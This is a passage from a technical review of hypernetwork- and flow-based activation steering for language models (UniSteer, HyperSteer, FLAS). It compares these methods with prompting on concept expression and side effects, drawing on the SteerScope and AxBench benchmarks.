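The researchers first record hidden states from the target and pair each one with a description. Training then takes a recorded state a₁ and random noise a₀, and mixes them at a random time t between 0 and 1:

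aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

L = ‖ v(aₜ, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀) ‖²

If the noise is −1, the recorded value is 3 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0 and the velocity field should output 4. This objective is called flow matching. Like the imitation losses used for other hypernetworks, it doesn't depend on the target model's output, and no gradient passes through the target model.

To steer with an edit strength of 0.3, UniSteer follows the flow backwards from time 1 to time 0.7 under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards to time 1 under the new description. Starting from pure noise would erase the hidden state's information about the rest of the text. The edited state should resemble those that the target model produces itself. In principle, this makes UniSteer less likely to activate a dormant direction, which is a risk when training rewards only the output.

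On AxBench's set of ten concepts, Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer with LoReFT, which learns a low-rank intervention for each concept.

| Target model | LoReFT | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.68 |

These scores are not comparable with those of FLAS or HyperSteer, which used Gemma models and more concepts. UniSteer also trained on a random part of the AxBench data, so some of the ten concepts may have been in its training data. UniSteer made little difference on instructions with several requirements. With five requirements, Qwen2.5-7B met 21.5% of them with or without UniSteer. With ten, it met 13.1% with UniSteer and 10.4% without.

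The same velocity field can classify text. UniSteer moves a hidden state backwards and then forwards under each candidate label, and chooses the label that brings it closest to its starting point. It distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 80% to 85% accuracy. However, an exact solution of the flow would return the hidden state to its starting point under every label. According to the published formulas, results differ between labels only because taking finite steps introduces numerical error, so it is unclear to what extent the classifier measures the fit between a label and a hidden state.

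### In what sense the flows are hypernetworks

HyperSteer and HyperTransport fit the usual definition of a hypernetwork because each outputs a set of numbers that fully specifies an intervention, after which the hypernetwork is no longer needed. A velocity field has to run again for each hidden state it changes, since it doesn't output such a set.

| System | Output | When the network runs |
|---|---|---|
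| HyperSteer, no context | One vector | Once per concept |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | One vector | Once per prompt |
| HyperTransport | A scale and a shift for each layer | Once per concept |
| FLAS | A velocity for each token | Three times per token |
| UniSteer | A velocity for each edited hidden state | Several times per edited state |

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both HyperSteer and FLAS as hypernetwork-based because each uses one shared network to generate interventions for many concepts from natural language. UniSteer also meets this criterion. DiffMask meets it only loosely, since its input is a hidden state rather than a description.

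FLAS also contains something closer to a hypernetwork in the strict sense. Its cross-attention turns the concept description into keys and values, which FLAS computes once and reuses for every step and token. The keys and values determine how the block changes any hidden state it receives, so they act as generated parameters. On this view, the layers that compute them are the hypernetwork, and the rest of the block is the network they control. Unlike a steering vector, the keys and values have no effect without that block, and they do not identify a direction in the target model that researchers could examine separately.

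## Independent tests of generated steering against prompting

The researchers who built HyperSteer and FLAS reported the AxBench scores for their own systems. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues, who did not work on either system, published SteerScope, a benchmark that compares both generators, prompting and 20 other methods under the same conditions. No activation steering method made the target model express a concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall.

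### Combining eleven side effects

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is concept expression, scored from 0 to 2 by GPT-4o-mini as in AxBench. Three concern other languages and training data, and the other eleven cover side effects.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Instruction relevance | Whether the answer addresses the instruction (0 to 2) |
| Fluency | Whether the answer reads well (0 to 2) |
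| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check |
| MMLU | Knowledge, with multiple-choice questions |
| SuperGLUE | Language understanding |
| MATH | Easy mathematics problems |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common falsehoods |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text does not settle the answer |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the text settles the answer |
| JailbreakBench, attacks | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer |
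| JailbreakBench, refusals | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses |

For each measure, Yang and colleagues compare the model with and without steering on the same questions and divide the loss by the measure's range:

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

The sign is reversed for bias, attacks and refusals, where lower is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven values of d.

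Because the composite is an average, a large loss on one measure can almost disappear in it. On one set of English prompts, for example, HyperSteer lowered the 2B model's instruction relevance by 0.343 and its fluency by 0.156. Both scales have a range of 2, so d is 0.172 for relevance and 0.078 for fluency. If nothing else changed, the composite would be (0.172 + 0.078) / 11 = 0.023. The same calculation gives 0.037 for FLAS and 0.006 for prompting.

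Tests may count some of the damage from strong steering as improvement, since a model that answers at random has a bias score near zero and an incoherent reply to a harmful request may be judged safe. Both effects would favour strong steering, so they are unlikely to explain why prompting did well.

### Stronger steering and greater damage

Yang and colleagues tested HyperSteer at 14 strengths and FLAS at five flow times. They tested prompting at one setting, with an instruction that the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for each concept. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. Methods trained by gradient descent mostly had a better trade-off between the two than DiffMean and other methods that don't use gradient descent.

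A-PSR shows why the extra measures matter, because it beat prompting on the AxBench score but had larger side effects. The method comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on hidden states, with a different strength at each token. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

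This does not mean prompting is better than every steering method on both counts. Any method has few side effects at a strength near zero, but it also has little effect on the concept. Some weak interventions raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU. Reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain did not come from any small disturbance whatsoever.

The equal weighting of the eleven measures is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They counted how often no other method, at any strength, had both higher concept expression and a lower composite than prompting. This was true in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model when weights were drawn evenly from all possible sets, and in 88.6% and 92.1% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

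On the 9B model, individual steering methods beat prompting on particular capabilities, so a user who cares about only one or two capabilities may do better with steering. The ranking of methods varied between measures, more so on the 2B model. False refusals stood out on both models because they correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures.

### HyperSteer, FLAS and prompting compared

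The next table compares the two generators with prompting on English instructions, using 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept. Each method uses the strength that gave it the best average AxBench score. Concept gain is the rise in concept expression over the unsteered model, and the two losses are the drops in instruction relevance and fluency. Overall gain is the rise in the AxBench score, which is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores.

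| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 0.584 |
| 2B, FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.615 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.913 |
| 9B, FLAS | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.183 | 0.854 |

On the 2B model, FLAS expressed the concepts most strongly but lost six times as much relevance as prompting. HyperSteer did worse than prompting on every measure. On the 9B model, both generators expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but lost more than ten times as much relevance.

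These results seem to conflict with FLAS's lead over prompting on AxBench. AxBench checks for side effects only on relevance and fluency, so a method can lead there while damaging abilities it does not test. This explains A-PSR's results but not those of FLAS, which scored below prompting in SteerScope even on the AxBench score.

A more likely reason is that the generators were trained on too few concepts. Yang and colleagues trained both on 500, while Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 and found that it needed far more than 500 to outperform prompting. However, that finding applies to new concepts, and SteerScope tests concepts from the training data, which should be easier.

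SteerScope also used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write both the steering prompts and the training answers, whereas AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek may have written better prompts, and the change removes any advantage the generators had from training on texts by the same model that judges the answers. HyperSteer was also smaller, with a four-layer hypernetwork. This probably mattered little, since Sun and colleagues found that a four-block version scored 0.713 on familiar concepts and a 20-block version 0.733.

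SteerScope is therefore a fair test of generators trained on 500 concepts, but it does not refute the result for FLAS trained on 16,000. It also does not test steering toward new concepts, which is the main reason to use a hypernetwork.

### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average overall gain in these four languages divided by the gain in English. For FLAS on the 2B model, the gains were 0.262 and 0.615, so

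retention = 0.262 / 0.615 = 0.43

| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The two generators lost their advantage in different ways on the 2B model. HyperSteer's concept gain stayed at 0.80, but its loss of relevance doubled to 0.721 and its loss of fluency nearly tripled to 0.446, so the model still expressed the concept but answered the question less well. FLAS's concept gain instead fell from 1.061 to 0.465. On the 9B model, FLAS kept most of its concept gain, and its lower retention came mainly from less relevant and less fluent answers.

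One possible explanation is that both generators take the target model's hidden states as input, and the hidden states from a Korean prompt may differ from those used in training. Prompting instead relies on the target model's ability to work across languages.

A method with high retention is not necessarily useful. On the 9B model, a linear probe had a retention of 1.23 but a gain of only 0.21 in English.

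### What "few examples" means for a shared generator

The full training data contain 144 labelled answers per concept, half of which express the concept. Yang and colleagues tested how much data each method needs by also training on 6, 12, 36 and 72 answers per concept and calculating the share of the full-data gain that each method kept. HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while FLAS, A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more.

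Six answers per concept give HyperSteer more data to learn from than DiffMean. DiffMean computes each vector from one concept's examples, so it has only six answers to use. HyperSteer learns from all the concepts together, which gives it 300 answers for the 50 concepts in this test, or 3,000 for the full 500. It also starts as a partial copy of the target model, so it begins with much of what that model has already learned. The result therefore shows that HyperSteer needs few examples of each concept, but not that it can learn from a handful of examples in total.

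A separate test with 24 answers per concept gives exact figures. The table sets them beside the overall gains in English after full training.

| Method | 2B, 24 answers | 2B, full data | 9B, 24 answers | 9B, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.171 | 0.854 |

The two tests used different settings to generate text, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Prompting uses no training data, so the difference between its scores on the two tests, at most 0.06, roughly indicates how much the change of test matters. HyperSteer kept about 78% of its gain on the 9B model but only 43% on the 2B model. FLAS kept 20% and 9%, respectively.

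These figures may understate how well FLAS performs, because Yang and colleagues kept the strength they chose using the full data. Jin and colleagues found that a longer flow time substantially strengthened concept expression in versions of FLAS trained on fewer concepts.

### How far the results apply

Both target models are small and date from 2024. Larger models follow prompts better, but they may also respond better to steering. Prompting's lead over HyperSteer in overall gain was 0.26 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model, so the results do not suggest that the lead grows with model size.

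Few tests cover other model families. FLAS scored 0.960 on new concepts with Qwen3-4B, but Jin and colleagues compared that score with prompting on Gemma-2-2B rather than on Qwen3-4B. Side effects can also differ sharply between models. In *SteeringSafety*, another benchmark, steering aimed at hallucination shifted political views by 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another.

SteerScope applies both generators at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B model. The choice of layer probably does not decide the comparison, because FLAS scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20 in experiments by Jin and colleagues.

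The AI judge is a further source of uncertainty. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with theirs about as well as theirs did with one another, but only moderately (0.58 and 0.57). Averaging over many answers reduces the judge's random errors, but not any consistent preference for one style.

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts that they used for evaluation, which favours methods with an adjustable strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied a method similar to DiffMean, choosing strengths that kept the estimated loss on three capability benchmarks within a limit and then testing them on new data. Only 37.5% of the chosen interventions still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three. Even interventions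 that met the limit could damage abilities outside the three benchmarks.

SteerScope appears to be the only independent benchmark of 2026 that includes generated steering, and it lists UniSteer without testing it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with three activation methods on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but included no generator. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10 out of 4 and the best activation method, RePS, scored 2.56. The gap was small for broad aims such as "high enthusiasm", where RePS scored 2.94. For exact requirements, such as including the word "hooray", RePS fell to 1.72 while prompting stayed at around 3.

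### What prompting cannot offer

Steering's main advantage over prompting is that its strength can vary continuously. Rewording a prompt also changes the strength, but in jumps that are hard to predict. SteerScope's second prompting method uses a fixed instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the 9B model, this instruction raised the concept gain from 1.084 to 1.453 and the loss of relevance from 0.038 to 0.514.

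Prompting can also fail when the request conflicts with the model's default behavior. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models to solve math problems and give the final answer in plain text, although such models tend to put it in a box. Steering controlled the format better than prompting on this task, but prompting worked well when the task was to use the box.

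Sun and colleagues add that a model may stop following a prompt's instructions or users may get around them. SteerScope does not test whether generated steering is harder for users to get around. Unlike prompting, steering also requires access to the model's hidden states.

Steering fewer tokens may avoid some of the side effects. HyperSteer and FLAS change the hidden state at every token, but Zhu and Zhu found that steering only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's abilities. They used existing steering directions, so the approach remains untested with a generator. *VISTA* already does something similar for free-text answers. Its hypernetwork generates 16 vectors that the target model processes like extra tokens at the start of the prompt.
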